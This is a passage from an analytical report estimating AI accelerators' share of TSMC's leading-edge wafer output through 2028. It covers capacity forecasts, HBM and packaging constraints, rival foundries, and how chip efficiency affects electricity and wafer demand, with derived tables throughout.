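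Epoch AI's data stop at the end of 2025, when most accelerators still used N5. The SemiAnalysis model that Chiam and colleagues described in March 2026 covers the years in which accelerators switch to N3. Nvidia is moving from Blackwell to Rubin, Google from its sixth-generation TPU to its seventh, and Amazon from Trainium2 to Trainium3. In each case the older chip uses a process in the N5 family and the newer one a process in the N3 family. AMD had already moved to N3 with its MI350.

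Network hardware is moving to N3 at the same time, including the switches that link accelerators and the signal processors in optical cables. Counting accelerators, host CPUs and network chips, Chiam and colleagues expect AI to use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026. Most of the rest goes into smartphones and ordinary CPUs. They expect AI's share to reach 86% in 2027.

Part of the rise to 86% comes from phone makers leaving N3 for N2. Suppose TSMC makes 100 N3 wafers, of which AI takes 58 and phones take 30. If the phone makers move to N2 and TSMC makes only 70 N3 wafers the next year, AI's share of N3 rises to 83% with no increase in AI chips. TSMC will in fact fill the freed N3 capacity, but 86% of N3 still can't stand for AI's share of TSMC's newest processes as a group, because the total for that group includes phone wafers made on N2.

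The forecast assumes that TSMC gives AI customers priority. Chiam and colleagues argue that it will, because accelerators earn it more money and the phone market has stopped growing. TSMC's accounts since March are consistent with a rapid shift towards N3, but they don't show who bought the extra wafers, and phone makers also buy N3. The table uses revenue splits from TSMC (2026) for the first quarter, TSMC (2026) for the second, and 张's (2026) transcript of the October earnings call, in *台积电法说会*, for the third. The 2026 wafer counts use Epoch AI's method and assume that its prices still apply and that wafers still bring in 85% of TSMC's revenue.

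| Quarter | TSMC's revenue ($ billion) | N3, share of wafer revenue | N5, share of wafer revenue | N3 wafers (thousands) | N5 wafers (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 28% | 35% | 400 | 576 |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 25% | 36% | 381 | 628 |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 30% | 33% | 512 | 644 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 33% | 28% | 655 | 635 |

On these figures, TSMC made about 3.46 million N3 and N5 wafers in the first nine months of 2026, as many as in all of 2025. N3 made up 45% of the total, up from 37% in 2025. The N3 counts are too high if TSMC has raised its prices.

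### From 12% to 60%

The two headline figures differ in the year, the chips they count, the nodes in the denominator and the nodes that accelerators use. The table changes one of these at a time, treating "just under 60%" as 58%. The shares in all but the first and last rows are derived using rough assumptions.

| Change | AI's share afterwards | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's first estimate for 2025 | 12% | – |
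| Use the later method and count only TSMC's wafers | 11% | −1 |
| Add host CPUs, network chips and smaller designers | 15% | +4 |
| Move from 2025 to 2026 | 36% | +21 |
| Drop N5 from the denominator, with AI's mix of nodes as in 2025 | 10% | −26 |
| Move AI chips to N3 | 58% | +48 |

Nobody publishes how many wafers the additional chips use, so the table adds an assumed third to the accelerators' total. Nvidia's NVL72 racks have one CPU for every two accelerators, or four accelerator dies. If a CPU needed as much silicon as one of those dies, CPUs would add a quarter. Network chips and accelerators from smaller designers would bring the addition to roughly a third. The resulting estimate is about 510,000 AI wafers in 2025.

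AI's 58% share of N3 output in 2026 equals 26% of combined N3 and N5 output, because N3 makes up 45% of the combined total. AI still needs N5 wafers too, and Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwell GPUs than Rubins that year. If AI uses N5 wafers at the same rate as in 2025, they add 10 percentage points, for a total of 36%. The total would be 31% if AI used N5 at half the 2025 rate, and 40% at one and a half times that rate.

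Dropping N5 from the denominator by itself reduces AI's share. All of Nvidia's accelerators in 2025 used N5, as did some of the other designers' chips. If half of the other designers' wafers were N3, then only 13% of AI's wafers were. With the same mix in 2026, AI would have 10% of N3. Its share reaches 58% because about 72% of its wafers are now N3. The size of these last two steps depends on the order of the table, so it makes more sense to add them. The change of nodes then contributes 22 points, about as much as a year's growth, while counting more kinds of chip contributes only 4.

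The growth step may be too large, because it implies that AI's wafer use more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, after slightly more than doubling the year before. If CPUs and network chips use more wafers than the table assumes, some of those 21 points belong in the step above. Higher N3 prices would matter less, since a 10% increase would lower the 36% only to 35%.

On any of these assumptions, AI uses roughly a third of TSMC's N3 and N5 wafers in 2026. The comparable figure for 2025 is 15%, which is Epoch AI's estimate when it includes the same kinds of chip.

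### Why revenue is a poor proxy

TSMC also divides its revenue by type of product. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing (HPC) brought in 68% of revenue, smartphones 21%, and cars and internet-connected devices 4% each. The HPC figure is far too high to use as AI's share of TSMC's output.

TSMC's HPC category covers much more than AI. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC defines the category as including PCs, tablets, game consoles, servers and base stations. Its list of HPC products includes laptop processors and gaming graphics cards as well as AI accelerators, so an N3 chip in a new laptop counts as HPC.

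HPC made up 51% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, according to the company, but the four accelerator designers used only about 7% of its N3 and N5 wafers, according to Epoch AI's data. In 2025, the designers' share of those wafers was about 10%, while HPC made up 57% of revenue in the third quarter, as Tom's Hardware reported in *TSMC posts record quarter results as skyrocketing AI and HPC demand drives*.

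Accelerators were a small part of HPC even when measured in dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on logic wafers and $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025. TSMC expects revenue of about $176 billion in 2026, 44% more than in 2025, which implies about $122 billion for 2025. The designers' $15.3 billion was therefore around 13% of TSMC's revenue, less than a quarter of HPC's 57% share. Including host CPUs and network chips would raise AI's share, but probably not to anywhere near 57%.

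More than half of that $15.3 billion went to packaging. A designer that adopts a larger, more expensive package increases AI's share of TSMC's revenue without using more logic wafers.

Revenue by node is closer to a wafer count, but it still overstates the share of newer processes because their wafers cost more. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 18% more from N3 than from N5, but at Epoch AI's prices it made only 3% more N3 wafers. The distortion is larger for N2, which has more expensive wafers and brought in 8% of wafer revenue, and for processes older than 7 nm, which have cheaper wafers and brought in 21%.

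The growth of HPC revenue is more informative than its level. HPC revenue rose from about $18.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $31.8 billion a year later, accounting for about 95% of the increase in TSMC's total revenue. Sales of game consoles and laptops can't plausibly have grown that fast, so most of the increase must have come from AI.

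## AI's possible share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2028

AI will probably use about 60% of the N3, N2 and A16 wafers that TSMC makes in 2028, or a little over 40% if N5 wafers are included. Both figures are derived estimates. SemiAnalysis' *Foundry Industry Model* has forecasts for TSMC up to 2030, but it is a commercial dataset, and the AI shares in SemiAnalysis' free articles stop at 2027. The 60% could easily be 50% or 70%, depending on how fast TSMC adds N2 capacity, how much of that capacity AI customers get, and whether memory makers can supply enough HBM.

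### How many wafers TSMC could make

TSMC publishes growth rates and opening dates for its fabs, but not wafers per month. At a symposium in May 2026, it projected that N2 and A16 capacity would grow 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Sees AI Wafer Demand Rising 11x From 2022–2026*. Two years at that rate would multiply capacity by 2.89. Asked about the projection on TSMC's July earnings call, Wei said growth would now be faster but gave no new rate. In October he said that yearly capacity for the N2 family would more than double in 2027.

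TSMC is also expanding N3, although it normally stops adding capacity once a node reaches its target, as Wei explained in April (TrendForce, *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand*, 2026). In the October call that 张 transcribed, Wei gave dates for four new N3 fabs. Two in Tainan are due to start volume production in the first half of 2027 and the first half of 2028, one in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. Wei said construction in Japan was going smoothly, but Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists it as stalled. TSMC is also converting N5 lines to N3, which is fairly cheap because N3 can reuse 85% to 90% of the tools.

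Monthly wafer figures come from analysts and from newspapers citing TSMC's suppliers. The table combines figures from 정's *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (2026), 董's *AI需求催化台积电加速扩产，2纳米月产能年底冲刺12万片*, and TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026).

| Date | N3 capacity (wafers a month) | N2 capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | Production just starting |
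| First half of 2026 | 150,000 | – |
| End of 2026 | 180,000 | 90,000–120,000 |
| Mid-2027 | 210,000 | 110,000 |

The reports agree on N3 capacity but not on N2. In mid-September, 정 put N2 capacity at 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. Two weeks later, 董 reported 120,000, after Apple, Nvidia, AMD and other customers raised their bookings by 10% to 20%. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) puts it at 100,000.

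Capacity at the end of a year is a poor guide to that year's output when a node is growing this fast. If N2 capacity rises steadily from almost nothing to 100,000 wafers a month during 2026, it averages 50,000, which gives 600,000 wafers for the year. The 70% growth rate then has two possible meanings:

- If year-end capacity grows 70% a year, it reaches 170,000 wafers a month at the end of 2027 and 289,000 at the end of 2028. The average during 2028 is about 230,000, or 2.8 million wafers for the year.
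- If yearly output grows 70% a year, TSMC makes 1.7 million wafers in 2028.

Wei's October statement of "more than double" falls between the two readings, since 2027 output would be 2.7 times that of 2026 on the first and 1.7 times on the second. If output doubles from 600,000 wafers in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2027, then grows 70% in 2028, it reaches about 2.0 million N2 and A16 wafers.

Suppliers expect TSMC's N3 capacity to reach 210,000 wafers a month by mid-2027, before three of the four new fabs open. Those three will still be ramping up in 2028. The five N2 fabs each reach about 20,000 wafers a month in their first year, so the three new N3 fabs might together add an average of 20,000 a month over 2028. That would bring N3 capacity to 230,000 wafers a month, or about 2.8 million for the year.

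The total for N3, N2 and A16 is then 4.8 million wafers, an average of 400,000 a month. TrendForce's September article also projects that combined N2 and N3 capacity will pass 400,000 a month by 2028, but this is a weak check because it too relies on TSMC's growth guidance. A reasonable range is 4.2 to 6.0 million wafers. The low end assumes that N2 output grows only 70% a year and the new N3 fabs are late. The high end assumes that N2 starts from 120,000 a month and its year-end capacity grows 70% a year.

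TSMC can make more wafers than its nominal capacity by pushing its lines harder and moving some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues expected N3 fab utilisation, meaning wafers made divided by nominal capacity, to pass 100% in the second half of 2026. But the revenue method used earlier gives 655,000 N3 wafers for the third quarter of 2026, or 218,000 a month, when reported capacity was 150,000 to 180,000 a month. Higher utilisation is unlikely to explain a gap of 20% to 45%, so N3 wafers probably now cost more than the $20,000 that the method assumes.

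### Three growth rates for AI

The projection starts from Epoch AI's first estimate of about 400,000 wafers for the four largest accelerator designers in 2025. The middle growth rate comes from TSMC, which expects wafers for AI accelerators to increase 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, or by a factor of about 1.82 a year (the fourth root of 11). TSMC did not publish the number of wafers in either year, so its statement can only be used for the growth rate.

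Growth of 2 times a year would roughly continue the rate Epoch AI found between 2024 and 2025. Growth of 1.5 times a year is slightly below what TSMC expected in January 2026, which was for its AI accelerator revenue to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year over five years. In July, Wei said growth would be stronger than that.

The table shows what each rate implies for 2028. The wider count starts from the earlier estimate of 510,000 wafers in 2025, which includes host CPUs, network chips and smaller designers' accelerators. All the 2028 figures are derived, and they assume that AI chips will no longer be made on N5 by then.

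| Growth per year | Accelerator wafers (millions) | Share of N3, N2 and A16 | Share including N5 | All AI wafers (millions) | Share of N3, N2 and A16 | Share including N5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.35 | 28% | 19% | 1.7 | 36% | 25% |
| 1.8 times | 2.3 | 49% | 33% | 3.0 | 62% | 42% |
| 2 times | 3.2 | 67% | 46% | 4.1 | 85% | 58% |

The shares that include N5 are based on an assumed output of 2.2 million N5 wafers in 2028, about as many as Epoch AI estimates TSMC made in 2025. That may be too low. According to Tom's Hardware, TSMC expects combined N3 and N5 capacity to grow 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, although Focus Taiwan reports the same rate for N3 alone. If the combined total grows that fast from its 2025 level, TSMC would make about 3 million N5 wafers in 2027. Using 3 million for 2028 would lower these shares by about a tenth.

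Uncertainty about TSMC's capacity affects the estimate less than uncertainty about the growth rate. With 3.0 million AI wafers, AI's share of N3, N2 and A16 capacity is 50% if TSMC makes 6.0 million wafers and 71% if it makes 4.2 million. Varying the growth rate gives a range of 36% to 85%.

### Checking the scenarios against 2026 and 2027

AI's wafer use in 2026 already looks higher than in any of these scenarios. N3 capacity of 150,000 wafers a month in the first half, rising to 180,000 by the fourth quarter, would produce about 1.9 million wafers over the year. At Chiam and colleagues' share of just under 60%, AI would use about 1.1 million of them, more than the 1.0 million across all nodes in the fastest scenario. Adding 200,000 to 450,000 N5 wafers for Blackwell and other older chips brings the total to roughly 1.5 million, three times the 2025 level.

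Nvidia's newer accelerators seem to need far more silicon, which makes such a jump more believable. Chiam and colleagues calculate that moving a quarter of the 437,000 N3 wafers meant for smartphones in 2026 to AI would produce about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. That is 156,000 wafers per million Rubins, compared with 67,000 per million B200s on Epoch AI's yields. Their Rubin figure may include the CPUs and switches that go with each GPU, which could explain part of the difference.

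AI's demand for leading-edge wafers would have to grow about 40% a year to rise from 1.5 million in 2026 to the middle scenario's 3.0 million in 2028. If demand kept growing at the rate of the past few years, 80% a year, it would reach 4.9 million in 2028, more than TSMC's whole output of N3, N2 and A16. In that case, TSMC's capacity would limit AI before 2028.

Another way to estimate the share is node by node. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86% of N3 in 2027. *Apple-TSMC*, an earlier SemiAnalysis report (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026), forecasts that Apple will take 48% of N2, which leaves 52% for everyone else, including other phone makers. The table assumes AI gets between a quarter and a half of the N2 family.

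| Node, 2028 | Wafers (millions) | AI's share | AI wafers (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3 | 2.8 | 86% | 2.4 |
| N2 and A16 | 2.0 | 25–50% | 0.5–1.0 |
| Total | 4.8 | 61–71% | 2.9–3.4 |

AI's share of N3 could fall after 2027 as more N3 fabs open and Nvidia moves to A16. If AI used 70% of N3, it would have 51% to 62% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity. Together, the two calculations give a range of 50% to 70%, with the middle growth scenario near the centre.

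Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast of 400,000 AI wafers a month is one of the few published figures to compare with this estimate. It is about 60% higher than the middle scenario. It equals the entire N3, N2 and A16 output estimated here, or 69% of the total when N5 is included. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to consume 77% of wafers used for AI processors in 2025* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that supports the mix of designers in Epoch AI's starting point, where Nvidia has nearly three quarters, but that estimate does not cover 2028.

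### Who gets the wafers

TSMC can't quickly make more wafers when customers offer to pay more, because it first has to build cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold its tools. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected this constraint to keep supply below demand for two years. TSMC announced the second new Tainan fab in October 2026 and plans to start production there in the first half of 2028, so a fab it approves much later than that one will add little to 2028 output. Until new fabs start production, a customer that wants more leading-edge wafers mostly has to take them from another customer.

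AI companies are in a strong position to do so. Their suppliers can point to several years of compute commitments from the major AI developers, while phone makers face weak sales because memory has become expensive. Wei said in October that TSMC was planning cautiously for 2027 because of consumer and price-sensitive markets, but that demand for its advanced processes was extremely strong. If phone makers cut their N3 orders by a quarter, as in Chiam and colleagues' example, that would free only about 109,000 wafers for AI, or 6% of N3 output in 2026.

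In *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, Chen (2026) reported in September that Amazon's chip design unit had obtained more N3 wafers, although Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity. Wei said TSMC also works with customers to balance wafers among CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators, since a data centre needs all of them.

Phone makers are the main reason AI won't take nearly all of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2028. Many are moving to N2, where their wafers still count toward the leading-edge total. If Apple takes 48% of 2.0 million N2 and A16 wafers, it will use 960,000, or 20% of TSMC's N3, N2 and A16 output. AI's share then can't exceed 80%, even if Apple buys no N3 wafers and every other wafer goes to AI chips. The 85% share in the fastest scenario would require Apple to give up some of its N2 wafers.

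Apple might have to. It has taken more than half of every new TSMC node since its first TSMC-made chip in 2014, so 48% would already be its lowest share of a new node. Kundojjala and colleagues made that forecast in January 2026, and the firm seems to have raised its AI forecasts sharply since. In January it forecast that Nvidia would overtake Apple on N3 only by the fourth quarter of 2027. By March it forecast that AI would take 86% of N3 for the whole of 2027, which would leave Apple far behind well before the fourth quarter.

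A16 also suits AI chips because it delivers power through the back of the chip, which helps large processors that run hot. Kundojjala and colleagues don't expect phones to use it. But TrendForce's September article lists Apple among the likely first customers, along with Nvidia, which plans to use A16 for its Feynman GPUs. Both reports could be right if Apple wants A16 for something other than phones.

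Apple's share of wafers should rise again with A14, the next node family. Kundojjala and colleagues expect Apple to take 67% of A14 wafers. Tom's Hardware expects volume production to start only in late 2028, so this will hardly affect that year, but it could lower AI's share of the newest nodes from 2029.

### Packaging

Accounts differ on how scarce CoWoS packaging is. In March Chiam and colleagues described it as tight but easing, because TSMC was sizing CoWoS capacity to match the N3 wafers available. In July Wei said packaging was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and Chen still reported a shortage in September. The later statements are better evidence for late 2026, and Wei has direct knowledge of TSMC's supply.

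TSMC plans to expand CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027. At 80% a year, capacity grows 10.5-fold between 2022 and 2026, almost exactly as fast as accelerator wafers. Forecasts for the following two years suggest that packaging can roughly keep up. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging Demand* (2025) projected 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026, and other reports suggest 260,000 by the end of 2028. Capacity would then be 2.6 times as large, while AI's logic wafers only double in the middle scenario.

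Larger packages could use up this margin. TSMC measures packages in reticles, one reticle being the largest area its lithography machines can print at once. Its biggest CoWoS package in production covers 5.5 reticles. *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium* (Chang and Chao, 2026) reports that a 14-reticle version with room for 20 HBM stacks should follow in 2028. If accelerators needed 30% more packaging area for each logic wafer, all the planned capacity would be in use. Counterpoint Research made its projection in October 2025, and TSMC may have passed 100,000 wafers a month since then, which would also make the margin smaller.

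Other companies can do some of the packaging. Nvidia has used Amkor, a packaging contractor, for some of its GPUs, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology, EMIB, to different degrees. Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* notes that a cloud company can send packaging to Intel without trusting Intel to make its most important dies. Wei welcomed Intel's packaging because the chips can still use TSMC wafers. More packaging at Intel would therefore tend to raise AI's share of TSMC's logic wafers.

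### Memory

HBM looks like a harder limit than packaging. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of designers' spending on components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. According to Chiam and colleagues, HBM also takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, and this could rise to nearly four times with HBM4.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much DRAM capacity AI would need in 2028. They calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free 7% of all DRAM, or nearly 80% of the HBM needed in 2026. The HBM needed in 2026 is therefore about 9% of DRAM output measured in bits.

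| Derived, with all DRAM bits in 2026 = 100 | 2026 | 2028, if HBM doubles |
|---|---|---|
| HBM bits | 9 | 18 |
| Wafer capacity per HBM bit, compared with ordinary DRAM | 3 | 4 |
| Wafer capacity for HBM | 27 | 72 |
| Share of the industry's 2026 wafer capacity (118) | 23% | 61% |

The total of 118 is 27 for HBM plus 91 for ordinary DRAM. The table holds HBM per logic wafer at its 2026 level, so doubling AI's logic wafers doubles the HBM. It leaves out increases in bits per wafer, which would lower the 61%. But accelerators are also getting more memory each. Rubin has 50% more HBM than Blackwell, and its successor Rubin Ultra has about four times as much as Rubin, although part of that increase comes from having more logic dies in each package.

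Memory makers will build new factories before 2028, but they now have less reason to use them for HBM. Ordinary DRAM prices have risen so much that its margins are close to, or above, those of HBM under existing contracts. Accelerator designers can respond by agreeing to higher HBM prices for 2027. They could also put less memory in each accelerator, which would reduce performance somewhat.

If memory makers supplied only enough HBM for half of the middle scenario's growth after 2026, AI would use about 2.25 million logic wafers in 2028, or 47% of N3, N2 and A16 output. That is just below the 50% to 70% range, so an HBM shortage is the most likely reason for a share near or below 50%.

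### Samsung and Intel

Samsung and Intel could also make the logic dies. Both had 2-nanometre-class chips on the market in early 2026, before TSMC's first were due, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Samsung has won orders for some of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make. Chang and Chao cite reports that about 55% of Samsung's 2-nanometre chips work, a yield that would make large accelerator dies expensive for Samsung to produce.

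Switching chipmakers is slow. Wei said that designing a chip for a new process, testing it and reaching high volume takes about five years. As TSMC's chairman he has an interest in making that argument, but customers do have to redesign a chip for each manufacturer's process. A designer that starts now could have some production at a rival in 2028, but probably not most of it.

Even if rivals win orders from TSMC, AI's share of TSMC's wafers may not fall while the shortage lasts. On the July call, Robert Sanders of Deutsche Bank said analysts assumed that demand for N3 and newer nodes was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could supply. Wei gave no figure but called the gap very big. If customers want 140 wafers and TSMC can make 100, rivals can take orders for 40 and TSMC will still sell all it can make.

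The effect on AI's share also depends on which customers leave TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple could move a fifth of its basic Mac processors to Intel, which would be worth $630 million at $18,000 per wafer. That is 35,000 wafers a year, less than 1% of TSMC's N3, N2 and A16 output in 2028. If AI customers took over that capacity, AI's share would rise slightly.

### A fall in AI spending

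TSMC's plans depend on AI companies continuing to increase their spending. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, but said he wasn't sure whether it would dip before then. He also discounts customers' forecasts. He said each customer is honest, but "all the truth together is not a truth", presumably because they can't all win as much of the market as they expect.

A small cut in AI companies' orders would only shorten the queue for wafers. A large cut would lower AI's share of output, by an amount that depends on whether other customers want the freed capacity. Suppose AI companies order 2.1 million wafers, 30% fewer than in the middle scenario. If phone and PC makers buy the other 0.9 million, AI's share of TSMC's N3, N2 and A16 wafers falls from 62% to 44%. If nobody buys them, TSMC makes only 3.9 million wafers, and AI uses 44% of capacity but gets 54% of output.

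The second outcome is more likely if spending falls suddenly, because phone makers plan their chips years ahead and can't move a design to a newer node within months. TSMC would then have idle fabs in 2028, and AI's share of its output would fall much less than AI demand.

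## Chip efficiency and its effect on both shares

More efficient chips are unlikely to lower AI's shares of US electricity and TSMC's leading-edge wafer capacity by 2028. They need less electricity and fewer wafers for the same work, but buyers want more accelerators than suppliers can make, so buyers will probably use better chips to do more computation. Electricity use could rise, because Nvidia's newest GPU draws more power for the same area of silicon.

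### Three kinds of efficiency

Analysts use "efficiency" for at least three ratios:

- Computation per joule is the number of arithmetic operations a chip does with one joule of energy, which is one watt for one second.
- Computation per wafer is the number of operations a year that all the accelerators from one wafer can do.
- Useful output per unit of computation is, for example, the number of tokens a language model produces per trillion operations. It depends mostly on software and on the model.

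Suppose a chip does 4 trillion operations per joule and a model needs 400 billion operations per token. The chip produces 10 tokens per joule, or 10 million tokens a second per megawatt. If programmers halve the operations needed per token, the same chip produces 20 tokens per joule. Tokens per megawatt, the measure Nvidia now advertises, therefore reflects gains in both hardware and software.

The table compares Nvidia's recent GPUs. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so all the speeds are for 8-bit numbers. Rubin's power figure comes from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). The other specifications come from Nvidia's comparison of its Hopper and Blackwell chips and its product page for Rubin. The last two columns are derived.

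| GPU | Large logic dies | Maximum power (W) | 8-bit operations per second (quadrillion) | 8-bit operations per joule (trillion) | Power per die (W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 700 | 2 | 2.9 | 700 |
| B200 | 2 | 1,200 | 5 | 4.2 | 600 |
| B300 | 2 | 1,400 | 5 | 3.6 | 700 |
| Rubin, lower power setting | 2 | 1,800 | Up to 17.5 | Up to 9.7 | 900 |
| Rubin, full power | 2 | 2,300 | 17.5 | 7.6 | 1,150 |

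Between the H100 in 2022 and Rubin in 2026, computation per joule rose by a factor of 2.7 to 3.4, or 28% to 36% a year. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports a slightly faster long-run trend, with efficiency doubling every two years.

But Epoch AI measures 16-bit operations, and Nvidia's efficiency gains on those have slowed to 6% to 12% a year. The H100 does 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per joule, and Rubin does 1.7 to 2.2 trillion. Chu and colleagues explain that Nvidia doubled the width of Rubin's arithmetic units for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but not for 16-bit ones. Much of the recent gain in efficiency therefore depends on models working well with shorter numbers. They often do, and Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format is usually within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy. But designers can't keep halving the length of numbers for long after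 reaching 4 bits.

No comparable test of Google's latest accelerator existed by July 2026. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) expected Google to submit results for its seventh-generation TPU to SemiAnalysis' public benchmark within a couple of months.

Computation per wafer is harder to measure. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, finds that 16-bit performance per chip grows 36% a year, but newer accelerators also contain more silicon. The B200 does 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations as the H100 with twice as many dies, so each die does 25% more. Rubin does 3.5 times as many as the B300 with the same number of large dies. Computation per wafer would also rise 3.5-fold if a wafer yielded as many Rubins as B300s, but the wafer counts given earlier suggest that it yields less than half as many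 Rubins as B200s, which would make the gain about 1.5-fold.

TSMC's new processes account for only part of these gains. Chu and colleagues list three changes behind Rubin's 3.5-fold increase: 40% more processing blocks, arithmetic units twice as wide and a clock 25% faster. The move to N3 made room for these changes. According to Nvidia, Rubin has 336 billion transistors, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion.

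Later processes will add little by 2028. A14 enters production too late to matter that year, though in Reuters' *Energy Use Forcing Rethink of AI Chip Design, TSMC Says* (2026), a TSMC executive expects A14 chips to use up to 30% less power than N2 chips, which would raise computation per joule by up to 43%. TSMC (2026) plans to start making N2U, a refinement of N2, in 2028. Compared with the previous version, N2U can cut power by 8% to 10% but fits only 2% to 3% more logic into the same area, so it helps computation per joule much more than computation per wafer.

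Useful output seems to be improving fastest. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token for a given level of model performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices also reflect cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so computation per token probably fell by less.

Measurements on real systems help separate software gains from hardware gains. The cloud company CoreWeave found that, at about 150 tokens a second per user, a pre-production Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack had in 2025. Ibarra and colleagues compared the same Rubin results with a Blackwell B300 rack running July 2026 software. Rubin produced about twice as many tokens per megawatt at speeds up to 100 tokens a second per user, and its advantage peaked at about four times near 200. At 150 tokens a second,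 Blackwell systems had therefore become roughly 2.5 to 5 times as efficient in a year, probably mostly through better software.

### One doubling under three limits

Two divisions link efficiency to the two shares:

electricity = computation ÷ computation per joule

wafers = computation ÷ computation per wafer

The effect of a better chip depends on what stays fixed. If buyers want a fixed amount of computation, doubling computation per joule halves electricity use. They need fewer wafers only if computation per wafer also rises.

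If wafer supply is the limit, companies buy every accelerator that TSMC's wafers can yield. Better chips then give them more computation, and electricity use depends on how much power the chips from each wafer draw. If electricity is the limit, companies use all the power they can get, and doubling computation per joule doubles their computation. They then need more wafers unless computation per wafer at least doubles too.

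The table shows these cases for a hypothetical fleet that starts with 100 units of computation, 100 TWh of electricity and 1 million wafers. Computation per joule doubles in every row. For simplicity, the new chips replace the whole fleet at once.

| What stays fixed | Computation per wafer | Computation | Electricity (TWh) | Wafers (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Unchanged | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |
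| Computation | Doubles | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wafers | Unchanged | 100 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Wafers | Doubles | 200 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Electricity | Unchanged | 200 | 100 | 2.0 |
| Electricity | Doubles | 200 | 100 | 1.0 |

Rubin's efficiency gains are less even. Compared with the B300, Rubin at full power does 2.1 times as many 8-bit operations per joule and 3.5 times as many per die. With a fixed supply of good dies, replacing B300s with Rubins would raise computation 3.5-fold and electricity use by 64%. With a fixed supply of electricity, computation would rise 2.1-fold and the fleet would need 39% fewer dies.

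Companies disagree about whether electricity or chip supply limits them more, and the answer probably varies among them. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72*, interprets Nvidia's emphasis on tokens per megawatt as a sign that it considers electricity scarcer than chips. The power settings buyers choose are better evidence than Nvidia's marketing. Rubin's owners can set a power limit in software, and running at full power produces more computation per chip but less per joule. A company with ample electricity and too few chips would choose full power. Chu and colleagues report that several large cloud companies and AI developers have run their GPUs below full power, partly because electricity was limited.

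Across the industry, though, wafer supply seems to be a tighter limit than power. If most buyers lacked the power to run new accelerators, they would eventually order fewer, but TSMC still can't meet demand for its newest processes. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* also lists a December 2025 article arguing that power is less of a bottleneck in the United States than most people think.

A limit on grid connections also differs from a limit on energy, because it caps peak power rather than total use. At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia described a system that smooths a rack's power draw and lowers its peak by 13% during training. With this and other measures, Nvidia expects to fit up to 40% more GPUs behind the same power supply, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A company that did this would need more wafers and would use more electricity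 through the same connection.

### Berkeley Lab's B300-equivalents

Berkeley Lab's electricity forecast corresponds to the case in which wafer supply is the limit. IDC counts GPUs in B300-equivalents by total die area, so a future GPU with four B300-sized dies counts as two B300s. IDC expects total die production to match its forecast even if future GPUs contain more or larger dies.

Smith and colleagues then assume that power scales with die area, so each equivalent draws as much power as a B300. They didn't use Rubin's specifications, although these were available. The rated power of their four-GPU servers stays flat from 2026 to 2030.

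This calculation doesn't include operations or tokens, so the electricity forecast would stay the same if Nvidia doubled computation per joule without changing the size or power of its dies. That is reasonable if buyers take every die, but the forecast would be too high if they wanted only a fixed amount of computation.

Counting die area also makes the forecast less sensitive to changes in Nvidia's plans, such as those for Rubin Ultra. *Kyber Rack* (heise online, 2026) reported in March that each Rubin Ultra would have four 800 mm² compute dies. According to *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* (Shilov, 2026), Nvidia had dropped that design by June for one with two dies. A forecast of GPU units would have to change, but the same die production still gives the same number of B300-equivalents.

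The assumption about power is weaker. It held well for chips from the H100 to the B300, which all use the N5 family and draw 600 to 700 watts per die. Rubin, on N3, draws 900 to 1,150 watts per die, 29% to 64% more than the B300. It has 62% more transistors, so at its full power setting, power has grown in line with transistor count rather than die area.

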